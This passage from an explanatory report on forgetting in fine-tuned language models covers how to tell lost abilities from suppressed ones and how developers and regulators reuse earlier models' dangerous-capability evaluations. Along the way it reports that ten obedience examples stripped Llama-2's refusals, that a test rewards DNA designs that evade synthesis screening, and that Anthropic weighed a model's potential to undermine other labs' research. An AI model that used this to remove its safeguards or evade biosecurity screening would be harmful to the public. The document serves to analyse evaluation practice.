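| 7.1B | 33.1% → 25.6% | 48.8% → 33.1% | 66% |

On MMLU, the smallest model started about two points above guessing and the largest about eight, and every model lost all or nearly all of that advantage. The largest model seems to have lost more only because it started higher, and Luo and colleagues suggest that higher starting scores could explain the trend. On the reading tests, where scores had more room to fall, the largest model lost the smallest share of its ability after the guessing level is subtracted from the scores before and after training. The same calculation shows no clear trend on the reasoning tests. The study is therefore weak evidence that larger models forget more.

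The results from Harmon and colleagues also depend on the measure. As a share of all items, losses from extra pretraining on code rose from 6.8% at 3B to 8.0% at 14B before falling to 6.4% at 32B. But larger models know more, so the same loss is a smaller part of what they had. Dividing each loss by the share of items the model had known gives a steadier pattern:

| Size of Qwen2.5 | Known items lost after code pretraining | Known items lost after instruction tuning |
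|---|---|---|
| 3B | 13.4% | 16.9% |
| 7B | 12.6% | 14.0% |
| 14B | 11.1% | 11.5% |
| 32B | 8.6% | 9.3% |

On this measure, the 32B model forgot a little over half as much as the 3B model. Some of the difference may be noise, since smaller models probably give less consistent answers. Alibaba may also have adjusted its training for each size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Thede and colleagues used the same training recipe for every model, apart from adjustments for computer memory. But their size groups contain different model families, with no Gemma model in the large group and no Llama in the small one. Families differed so much in how they forgot that this mismatch could easily hide a moderate effect of size. They also note that measuring relative change makes models with higher starting scores look more stable. Size had a clear effect only on citing sources, where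 smaller models declined more.

Luo and colleagues also trained their models more heavily, making three passes through each task's data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while Thede and colleagues made one pass at 0.000001. Heavy training on narrow tasks can erase most of an ability in models of any size tested, which makes differences between sizes hard to see.

A buyer can most safely conclude that a larger model from the same family will probably keep a somewhat greater share of its earlier abilities after similar training, but the effect of size is too small to justify skipping a test. Among the 7B reasoning models above, the choice of training data more than doubled the loss of ability.

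### What the remedies cost

Merging is a cheap way to try to recover lost abilities, because it requires no new training. In its simplest form, a developer takes a weighted average of the two models' weights:

merged = α × original + (1 − α) × fine-tuned

The earlier example with two weights shows the difficulty. After learning task A, the network had weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and training on B changed them to 0 and 0.5. Averaging the two models gives weights of 0.25 and 0.5, so the output is 0.75 on A, where the target is 1, and 0.25 on B, where the target is 0. Moving the weights further back towards the original ones improves the output on A but worsens it on B. The weights that solve both tasks, 0 and 1, are not between the two models, so no average of the two produces them.

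Thede and colleagues found the same trade-off in medium-sized language models trained on legal data. The more weight they gave to the original model when merging, the less the merged model forgot and the less it improved on legal tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B, they compared simple averaging with several more elaborate methods, including ones that discard most of the changes to the weights before merging. For the same reduction in forgetting, some methods lost more legal performance than others, but all lost some.

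Merging can also damage both sets of abilities. When Harmon and colleagues merged OpenThinker3 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the merged model lost between 26% and 34% of MMLU items compared with the Qwen model and gained about 2%. It often repeated words without reaching an answer. Merging the older OpenThinker with the same Qwen model worked much better. At the better of two settings, the merged model lost 6.6% of all items compared with OpenThinker and gained 12.1%. Harmon and colleagues suspect that merging fails when training has moved the weights too far, and note that successful studies often combined eight or more models instead of two. Merging is still worth trying, provided that someone tests the result, because a 2024 study they cite found it the most efficient of several remedies for losses caused by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

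LoRA, which trains a small correction to the weights, caused a similar loss of ability. Thede and colleagues found that a larger correction or a higher learning rate improved legal performance but increased forgetting. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) had already reported a close relationship between learning and forgetting in Llama 2 7B Chat, with the model forgetting more the better LoRA fitted the new data. Forgetting also grew predictably with the number of weights trained and the number of training steps, so stopping early reduced both forgetting and learning.

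A small sacrifice on the new task can sometimes preserve much more of a model's older abilities. In the experiment by Joshi, Srebro and Malach, models trained with gentler settings scored about one point lower on the new task but retained nine more points of older abilities. A developer should therefore measure both at several settings, because the last small improvement on the new task may cause most of the forgetting.

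General data had no consistent effect on forgetting when Thede and colleagues replaced the legal mixture with Tulu 3, a large public collection of general instructions and preferences, or when they removed the general half of the legal mixture. With Tulu 3, for example, the models kept more of their ability to produce a required format but became worse at refusing unsafe requests. Replay has succeeded in continued pretraining, but it mixes in the model's own earlier data. General data from another source may teach the model new behaviors instead of preserving its old ones.

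The most promising remedy in the study was adding DPO after instruction tuning. The Llama models' loss in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and the coverage of their answers went from 14.1% below the original to 4.8% above it. Average legal performance also improved. Thede and colleagues caution that recovered scores might not reflect recovered ability, because a model could improve its coverage by padding its answers. People would have to read the answers to check this.

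### Compressed and distilled copies

Compression can change many individual answers while barely changing the average score. When Kübler and colleagues compressed Llama 3.1 8B to use 8-bit weights and calculations, its answers went from right to wrong on about 4.3% of items and from wrong to right on about 4.4%. For the 4-bit version, the figures were about 7.2% and 5.5%. By comparison, when the uncompressed model was run a second time, about 0.6% of items went from right to wrong.

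These losses are less worrying than the same number caused by further training. Most were on items that the original model also got wrong in some of its runs, so compression had mainly changed the outcome of uncertain answers. The 8-bit version is probably good enough for a chatbot that needs roughly the original's average quality, but it may answer particular questions differently, so anyone who has checked the original's answers to those questions would need to run them again.

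A distilled model that starts from existing weights can forget some abilities while learning others from its teacher. DeepSeek made the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models this way, by training existing Qwen and Llama models on reasoning produced by its much larger R1. They lost between 6.0% and 9.3% of items and gained between 10.0% and 15.4%. The 8B Llama version gained 35% and lost 3.3% in mathematics, but it lost 29% and gained 2.8% on the two culture tasks.

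These figures compare each distilled model with its own starting model. The losses on the culture tasks show that a distilled model can lack an ability its starting model had. Measuring how many of R1's abilities each distilled model acquired would require running R1 on the same items.

### The missing comparisons

All of these comparisons use models with publicly available weights, because outsiders can run them before and after training. Most of the models are small by current standards, and the oldest came out before reasoning training was common. It is unknown whether the largest commercial models lose as much ability at each stage.

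Developers of closed models could measure how much ability each kind of further training removes, but they rarely publish comparisons between their own training stages. There are a few older reports. Hou and colleagues describe how OpenAI mixed pretraining updates into InstructGPT's training with human feedback to reduce the loss of earlier abilities, now often called the alignment tax. Harmon and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, said that instruction tuning had made even a 67B model worse at completing sentences.

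Customers who can fine-tune a closed model can measure how much ability the fine-tuning removes by comparing their version with the standard one on each benchmark item. They usually can't do this for the stages before release, because developers seldom offer the intermediate checkpoints. So if the standard version lacks an ability, customers can't tell whether post-training removed it or pretraining never produced it.

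## Telling a lost ability from one that is harder to bring out

A model that fails an item its parent passed may still have the ability the item requires. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their counts of forgetting can include knowledge the model still had but their test did not bring out. Some models put the right answer inside code or gave a number instead of a letter, which shows that they followed instructions less well, not that they had forgotten history or arithmetic.

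A model can also mistake the question for a different kind of task, refuse to answer, or lack the thinking budget it had before, the last of which is one suggested explanation for Opus 4.7's low MRCR scores. In these cases the ability is suppressed, meaning that the weights still support it but the usual prompts no longer bring it out. A better prompt or a little retraining can bring it back, while a lost ability has to be learned again from scratch.

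### Evidence that fine-tuning redirects a model

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) argue in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* that fine-tuning can suppress an ability without erasing it, by skewing how the model infers from the prompt which task to do. A model fine-tuned to summarise documents, for example, might summarise one that it was asked to translate. They found that a different prompt could restore abilities that seemed to have disappeared.

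Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, tested the same knowledge in two forms. In the knowledge form, the model completes a sentence such as "The capital city of Japan is". In the instruction form, it follows an instruction, such as choosing the number of the right answer from a list. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on six tasks in turn, including code completion and science questions, and measured its accuracy on four general benchmarks before and after. Accuracy fell by 10.24 points in the instruction form but rose by 1.93 points in the knowledge form.

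The model seems to have kept the facts but become worse at using them as instructed. However, the researchers counted whichever possible answer the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so the result doesn't show that it would give the right answer in ordinary use.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model on fictional people so that they knew exactly what it had learned. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer. The model learned the attributes of 100,000 people in pretraining and then learned to answer questions about them. When they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

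They then retrained the damaged model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The halves didn't overlap, so a model that no longer had the facts should have scored close to zero. The damaged model scored nearly 100% when they retrained it after those 150 steps, and 96% when they waited until the end of the new training. They call this kind of drop "spurious forgetting". The recovery is more convincing because the retrained model had to give the whole answer exactly, while the earlier 10% score counted only the first token.

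Their experiment on safety training is weaker evidence that the ability survived. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every harmful request in a standard test, but none after training on ten examples that encouraged absolute obedience. Training on ten examples of refusals brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. But refusing is easy to learn, and a model that had never had safety training might have learned it from the same ten examples. Training such a model on them too would help show whether the ability was recovered or newly learned.

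*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, a 2025 paper that builds on this work, argues that the disruption mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so retraining only the output layers can reverse it. If that is right, writing the first few words of the answer for the model would be an easy way to check for a suppressed ability.

### A shared shift and a slower loss

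The newest evidence confirms that forgetting can be spurious but also shows a real loss. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model on two groups of fictional people, A and B, whose details, such as hometowns, came from separate lists, so no hometown appeared in both groups. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose details all came from B's list. The model's recall of the facts about group A collapsed, then partly recovered as it learned the new facts, although it never saw the old ones again. After that, its recall slowly declined for good.

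An example with invented numbers shows why the collapse could reverse. A model scores every possible answer and tends to choose the highest. Suppose that for one person in group A, the right answer, Boston, scores 8, while other cities on A's list score at most 5 and cities on B's list at most 4. All the new answers come from B's list, so training raises the scores of B's cities for everyone, say by 6. The best of them now scores 10, and the model no longer answers "Boston". But Boston still scores higher than the other cities on A's list, and subtracting 6 from the scores of B's cities makes it the answer again.

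Palit and colleagues did something similar with the real model. When they subtracted the average change in scores from each old fact's scores, the collapse disappeared. A slow decline remained, caused by changes specific to each fact that accumulated as training continued. Palit and colleagues consider only this part of the forgetting catastrophic.

They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, on new facts and tracked its recall of real facts it already knew. Recall fell whether the new facts were about invented people or real products, but it recovered only with the invented people, whose employers and cities the researchers had assigned at random. Products give hints about their makers, as a car model does about its carmaker, and the researchers think the shared shift remained because it kept helping the model guess.

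Removing the largest component of the change in each table of weights largely reversed the collapse with the invented people and restored most of the old facts with the products, although it also lowered recall of the new facts. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. This is strong evidence that much of the forgetting was a loss of access to facts the model still stored, but it comes from one pretrained model with about a billion weights.

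### Repairing a model without retraining it

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir claim that a simple calculation can repair much of the damage from fine-tuning. It needs no data or further training, only the original and fine-tuned weights. For each table of weights, the method has five steps:

1. Subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get the change.
2. Split the change into simple patterns ranked by size, using singular value decomposition.
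3. Estimate the level of random noise from the median size of the patterns.
4. Discard every pattern below a threshold, which for a square table is about 2.86 times the median.
5. Add the remaining patterns to the original weights.

The method is based on the assumption that a few large patterns contain what the model learned about the new task, and that the many small ones are mostly a by-product of training that can damage other abilities. In one table from Llama-3.2-3B, only 30 of 3,072 patterns were above the threshold.

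Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two small models on seven tasks each and tested the resulting 14 models on nine benchmarks. Fine-tuning lowered 30 of the 126 scores by at least three points. On average, the repair recovered 80.9% of each of these drops and kept 97.3% of the score on the new task. The results for Qwen3.5-4B include large recoveries and clear failures:

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
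|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.0% | 1.1% | 81.6% |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 47.7% | 30.0% | 47.6% |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 86.4% | 77.1% | 75.2% |
| Ranking answers (WikiQA) | Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 86.4% | 89.9% | 78.7% |
| Logical reading (ReClor) | General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 47.7% | Within 3 points of the original | 28.9% |

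After the training on RTE, the repair fully restored general knowledge but did not improve performance on science questions. In the last two rows, it caused damage that fine-tuning had not. A developer who uses the method would therefore need to test the repaired model as thoroughly as any other new checkpoint.

Merging the original and fine-tuned models by simple averaging repaired almost as much of the damage (76.3%) as the new method did. The new method's main advantage was that it kept more of the improvement that fine-tuning had made on other benchmarks, 73.1% compared with 55.8% for averaging.

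The recoveries show that the damage was largely separable from the new skill. They don't show that the fine-tuned model still had the abilities, because the repair starts from the original weights, and discarding all the changes fine-tuning made to them would restore everything the original model could do. A fine-tuned model could therefore have lost an ability completely, and someone with the original weights could still restore it with little loss of the new skill.

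The method also seems to conflict with the results from Palit and colleagues, who restored old facts by removing the largest component of the weight change. Abro and Tahir keep the largest components and remove the rest. Both findings could be right, since the experiments differ in their models, tasks and length of training, but there is no general rule yet about which part of a weight change to undo.

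### Solutions that come and go during training

A model can also solve a problem at an intermediate checkpoint and fail it at the end of the same training run, even though its overall performance has improved. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) calls this "temporal forgetting". Harmon and colleagues report that this study found it often, in models of different sizes and after both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

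Some of this apparent forgetting must be luck. Suppose a model has a constant 20% chance of solving a problem and gets one attempt at each of eight checkpoints. The chance that at least one of the first seven attempts succeeds and the last one fails is (1 − 0.8⁷) × 0.8, or about 63%. Most such problems would look temporally forgotten even though the model's chance of solving them had not changed.

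The study's proposed remedy, temporal sampling, also suggests a fairer test. It divides a fixed number of attempts among several recent checkpoints instead of giving them all to the last one. If, say, 64 attempts spread over eight checkpoints solve clearly more problems than 64 attempts by the final checkpoint, the earlier checkpoints could solve problems that the final one solves less reliably. If the results are about the same, luck is enough to explain the apparent forgetting. The test requires the intermediate checkpoints, which usually only the developer has.

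### Five tests, from cheapest to most expensive

Before concluding that a model has lost an ability, a tester can try several methods of bringing it out. It helps to try each method on a control too: a model of similar size and general ability that never had the lost ability. Without a control, it's hard to tell whether a method recovered the ability or supplied it.

The easiest test is to restore the old prompt, harness, token limit and thinking budget, and to check the failed answers for refusals and formatting errors. If the score recovers, the ability is still there and the change in conditions caused the drop. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence of a loss, because the model may need a different prompt from the one that worked for its parent.

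Next, the tester can add a few worked examples to the prompt. If the model then succeeds, that is good evidence that it kept the ability, provided the examples couldn't have taught it. Five questions and answers about capital cities don't reveal a sixth capital, but five examples of a simple code might teach the code. Failure is only weak evidence that the ability is lost, because the examples can themselves lower accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues gave their fine-tuned model worked examples, its accuracy was 14.67 points lower than without them.

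Sampling many answers can reveal an ability that has become unreliable. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. This works only when the answer is hard to guess, since random guessing on a question with four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. If all 100 attempts fail, the success rate under those conditions is probably below about 3%, but it may be higher with another prompt.

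To look for an ability in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, a tester needs access to the weights. The tester trains a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the right answer from the activations, and checks it on new items. Palit and colleagues cite several studies in which probes could still solve old tasks that a network's outputs no longer solved. If a probe succeeds and the same probe fails on the control, the information is present, but the model may not be able to use it. If the probe fails, the information may still be in another layer or in a form too complex for a simple classifier.

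Jiang and colleagues used activations to test whether the model can use what it has. They ran the model on worked examples, found the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that mattered most for the right answer, and combined their average activations into an "instruction vector". Adding this kind of vector while the model answered without examples raised its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, from 24% to 68% in one comparison. They also report that it could restore performance after fine-tuning. A failure to restore performance wouldn't establish a loss either, because the vector may not have captured the task.

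The test that takes the most compute is to retrain the model briefly and compare how fast it relearns with how fast the control learns. For facts, the tester can retrain on half of the items and test on the other half, as Zheng and colleagues did. For a general skill, the retraining examples can teach the rule itself, so success on new items isn't enough to show that the skill survived, and the comparison of speeds matters more. If the fine-tuned model regains the skill after 50 examples and the control needs 2,000, much of what the fine-tuned model had learned probably survived. Psychologists call this advantage "savings", and researchers found it in small neural networks in the 1980s. Relearning no faster than the control is the strongest sign of a real loss that these tests can give, but it isn't proof, because the model might have relearned faster with a different learning rate or different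 examples.

### An invented diagnosis

Suppose that a seed company fine-tunes an open model to answer customers' emails. The original model could name the botanical family of 82% of 200 plant species, but the new one manages only 21%. The company picks another model of similar size that knows little botany as the control. All the numbers here are invented:

| Test | Fine-tuned model | Control |
|---|---|---|
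| Default prompt | 21% | 6% |
| Original prompt and token limit, with answers read by hand | 34% | 6% |
| The same, with five worked examples | 47% | 9% |
| At least one right answer in 20 attempts | 66% | 31% |
| Retrained on 100 species, tested on the other 100 | 74% | 12% |

The original prompt recovers 13 points, so part of the drop came from the prompt, the token limit or the answer format. Worked examples add another 13 points for the model but only three for the control, so they mostly bring out knowledge the model already had. The result for 20 attempts is less informative because the control also improves a lot by guessing common families. The company skips the probe because training one would take many examples of each plant family.

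Retraining gives the clearest result. The company kept each genus within one half of the species, so the model could not learn one oak's family and apply it to another. The fine-tuned model rose 53 points above its default score, while the control rose only six. Even after subtracting six points for new learning, retraining recovered 47 of the 61 points the model had dropped, or about three-quarters. Most of the missing botany knowledge was therefore suppressed. The remaining eight-point gap between 74% and the original 82% could be a real loss, insufficient retraining or chance, and 100 species are too few to tell.

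### Default behaviour, and what a model could be made to do

The seed company's customers need the model to name plant families when they ask in an ordinary email, and it does so 21% of the time. Knowledge that is still in the weights doesn't help them if the model doesn't use it in its reply. The company can use the diagnosis to choose a remedy, such as a better prompt or some botany in the next round of training, but it should judge the model by its score under the conditions customers will use it in.

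A risk assessor needs to know what a determined person could get the model to do. If the ability were designing a pathogen, the 74% after brief retraining would matter more than the 21% by default. This is especially true when the weights are public, because anyone with the equipment can run all five tests and keep the result. Refusals are weak evidence that such a model is safe, since Zheng and colleagues removed them from Llama-2-7B-Chat with only ten examples.

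Refusals can also weaken unintentionally. After Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on pronoun puzzles, it refused 75.5% of harmful requests, down from 88.0%. An organisation that adapts a model for a harmless purpose therefore has to check what the new version does by default as well as what it can do.

Since no test can prove that an ability is absent, an assessor who finds nothing should report how hard they tried. "The model failed" is much less useful than "after retraining on 5,000 examples at three learning rates, the model did no better than the control". From the second statement, readers can estimate how much effort an attacker would have to exceed, and another assessor can check the result by trying harder.

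## When an earlier result can stand in for a new test

Testing a model for dangerous abilities with as much effort as a determined attacker would make is slow and expensive, especially when it requires human experts. Developers therefore sometimes rely on an earlier model's results instead. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, both released in 2026, and published enough detail for outsiders to check the reasoning.

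Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training produce a known type of weapon. It crosses CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type. A model crosses another threshold, for AI research, if it can replace the company's researchers or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress.

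### Opus 4.8 and a stronger reference model

Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 only automated tests for weapons-related abilities because it judged that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model to which it had restricted access. It had already tested Mythos Preview with its full range of methods, including expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift trials, which measure how much more people achieve with the model than without it.

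Three conclusions about Opus 4.8 depend heavily on this comparison:

- New weapons (CB-2): Anthropic repeated its conclusion about Mythos Preview, which had not crossed the threshold.
- Chemical weapons: Red-teamers had found Mythos Preview good at combining information from the literature, but prone to errors that would make an attempt fail. Anthropic treated this as the upper limit for Opus 4.8, based on its automated biology tests and one test of organic chemistry.
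- AI research: Opus 4.8 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic said its conclusions about Mythos Preview therefore "carry over directly", and did not repeat its staff survey. It did collect examples of the model's failures from about 5,600 sessions of internal use.

It ran new cybersecurity and alignment tests. For known weapons (CB-1), it assumed that Opus 4.8 might have the ability and applied strong safeguards.

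The comparison is fairly convincing for biology because it draws on biology tests as well as the overall ranking. Opus 4.8 scored lower than Mythos Preview on seven of nine general life-science tests, matched it on one and scored higher on one. But Opus 4.8 also scored higher on two of the tests related to biological weapons.

One of these tests measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic says this was mainly because its grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach Mythos Preview took. In the other test, the model predicts how well a set of RNA sequences will perform. Opus 4.8's predictions had a correlation of 0.786 with the true ranking, against 0.768 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic discounts this lead because a real project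 would make only the most promising sequences. On the top 5%, Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview 0.214.

Both explanations are plausible, but they would be stronger if Anthropic had fixed the grading script and rerun Mythos Preview, and had chosen the top-5% measure before seeing the results. A developer that expects the new model to be weaker will naturally look harder for faults in the tests where it did better.

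A capability ranking also doesn't reflect who can use a model. Mythos Preview was available to a limited group and Opus 4.8 to the public, so the same ability could do more harm in Opus 4.8. Anthropic recognised this when assessing the risk of the model itself misbehaving, and also considered whether general release might allow the model to undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

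### Opus 5 and a near tie

In July 2026, Anthropic judged Opus 5 "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 posed very low alignment risk, based partly on this judgement and partly on new tests of the model's behaviour. To assess weapons risk, it compared Opus 5 with Claude Mythos 5 and again left out expert red-teaming and uplift trials. It said these methods are unlikely to change the risk assessment for models that don't advance the frontier of capabilities.

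That reason is much weaker when the two models are about equally capable:

| Measure | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index (95% interval) | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) |
| Virology questions with images | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | 99 | 132 |

Opus 5 matched or slightly outperformed Mythos 5 across the automated biology tests, but Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was less capable with respect to CB-2, mainly because of a small protein design experiment. Each model had 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related protein. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its only run. An early snapshot of Opus 5 had two runs at different effort settings. In one, it stopped trying to distinguish the two proteins and delivered 17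 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered no designs and produced no output for the last eight hours.

Anthropic says that Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work. Its results on the RNA task fit this account, since it fell slightly behind Mythos 5 on most measures when both had longer to improve on earlier attempts. But there were only three runs, and one of the models was unfinished. A better prompt or harness might also correct the habit of getting stuck in checks. If so, Opus 5 has the ability, but it is hard to bring out. For CB-2, where a determined team would try to correct the habit, expert red-teaming would have been more informative than another automated test.

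An overall ranking can miss differences in specific abilities such as cybersecurity. The two models are statistically indistinguishable on the index, but Mythos 5's count of complete exploits was a third higher. Anthropic found this gap because it tested cybersecurity directly.

On AI research, Anthropic relied on more than the comparison. Its staff used Opus 5 extensively and did not find it close to replacing senior researchers, and the company's internal measures did not show that AI had doubled the pace of its progress. Anthropic could no longer use its older suite of research tasks to rule out a dangerous level of ability, because recent models exceed the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks.

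### Rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered every frontier model the company planned to release. It also listed changes that could require an existing model to be reassessed, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if they meant the earlier reports no longer reasonably applied. Incremental updates and distilled models needed assessment if they showed "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability. This rule works only if someone tests every update, since otherwise nobody would notice an unexpected gain.

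In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. This schedule has the advantage of not depending on the developer's own view of whether a model has changed much. But a small amount of training can alter a model's behaviour long before the next test is due.

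### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union has written this kind of comparison into a formal procedure. In July 2025, the European Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers comply with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Commission says the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text.

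Under the Code, a company can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk, such as cyberattacks. The reference must have gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report. A model that was on the market before the Code came out can also serve, even without that assessment. In either case, the company must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

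- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant light-weight benchmark of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The company may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safety measures that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

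A company that meets these conditions doesn't have to arrange an independent external evaluation for that risk, give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to that report. The company must still assess the risks itself before release and explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies.

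The exemptions therefore mostly remove outside scrutiny, when the company itself has judged that little has changed. Outside evaluators are the most likely to notice if that judgement is wrong.

The condition on benchmark scores is stricter than an overall ranking because it applies to every relevant benchmark. With Mythos Preview as the reference, Opus 4.8 would not have met it automatically, because two of its biology scores were higher. Anthropic would have had to show that those scores were errors or made no material difference to the risk. Opus 5 would have been a harder case, since it scored higher than Mythos 5 on several tests.

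Small permitted increases could also add up. Suppose each release scores one point higher than the previous one, which the company uses as its reference. After eight releases, its model scores eight points higher than the last one that outsiders had to evaluate. The Code requires a safety margin for uncertainty, which should limit this, but its conditions don't expressly rule it out.

If a reference model loses its status, for example because someone finds that its risks are unacceptable, a company that relied on it has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. Companies must also repeat the full risk assessment when something materially undermines their case that a model is safe. The Code's examples include further post-training, new tools, more computing power when the model runs, serious incidents, and better evaluation methods. If a company deliberately changes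 the model, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change.

### When a modified model counts as new

The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a modified model is legally a new one. According to the text that PPC Land (2025) published, a model's life begins with its large pretraining run, and everything the same company later does to it belongs to the same model. So a checkpoint that the company has heavily retrained is still legally the same model, however many of its abilities have changed. But this definition doesn't excuse the company from testing, because it must assess the most serious risks continuously throughout the model's life.

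Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the legal question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The GPAI guidelines use training compute as an indication of this. The modifier becomes a provider, with its own legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that this threshold never applies to the original developer.

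If the modifier can't be expected to know the original figure, the threshold is a third of a fixed amount, which the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives as 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and 10²³ for others. A modifier above the threshold normally has to document only its own changes, but one that modifies a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties that apply to such models.

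Very few companies that modify a model will use a third of its original training compute. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so if the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would need more than 5 trillion to cross the threshold. Fine-tuning on 60,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each uses 60 million tokens, about 80,000 times fewer than that. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the threshold was set high so that most fine-tuning doesn't create obligations.

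This is a poor guide to whether an ability has survived, though it may be a sensible way to spare small companies paperwork. Thede and colleagues found substantial losses in some models after training on about that many examples. A company that buys a fine-tuned model can't infer from the model's legal status that the original's test results still apply.

### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommended that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Other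 significant changes generally need a new submission.

For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain software that detects lung nodules so that it works with images from a new scanner. The plan would specify the test images and the minimum accuracy for both the new and old scanners. A retrained version that did well on the new scanner but fell below the minimum on the old ones would fail.

The main advantage is that the manufacturer chooses the tests and pass marks before the new version exists, so it can't decide afterwards that a disappointing result came from the wrong measure. US law also prevents the gradual drift that the EU's conditions allow. Any device compared with one that has such a plan must be compared with the version the FDA originally authorised, before any changes under the plan.

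Developers of general-purpose models can't copy this fully because their models, unlike medical devices, have no defined intended use. The approach suits their customers better. A law firm that uses a model to compare contracts knows what it needs the model to do, so it can choose its test files and set its pass marks before the next update.

### Why absence and presence carry over differently

Anthropic's reasoning about new weapons is that if a stronger model lacks an ability, a weaker one probably lacks it too, as long as it's also weaker in the relevant field. The same argument doesn't work from a weaker model to a stronger one.

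A model's low score on a benchmark can be a poor guide to how its successor will do. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic ran it on 41 flaws, with five attempts at each under two conditions. Opus 4.8 produced two complete exploits, and Opus 5, released two months later, produced 99. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and that the improvement probably came from general gains.

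Further training can also give a model a dangerous ability it lacked, or remove refusals that hid one it already had. A negative result applies only to the checkpoint tested and the amount of effort put into the test.

Finding that a dangerous ability is present is a better basis for assumptions about later models. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 abilities because it was broadly more capable than earlier models the company had treated that way. If this assumption is wrong, the only consequence would be some unnecessary safeguards.

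The serious mistake with a useful ability is to assume that a model has it. A fine-tuned model may have lost the ability, and people relying on the model may not find out until it fails. A good result for the original model is a reason to try the fine-tuned one, but not a substitute for testing it. A stronger successor is more likely to have kept the ability, because models that lead on some benchmarks tend to do well on others, but Opus 4.7's results on MRCR show that a successor can still lose a narrow skill.

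Evaluators should assume that a new model may have a dangerous ability until someone has looked hard for it, and that it may lack a useful ability until someone has seen the model use it. If these assumptions are wrong, they do less harm than the opposite ones would.

### Safety behaviour after ordinary fine-tuning

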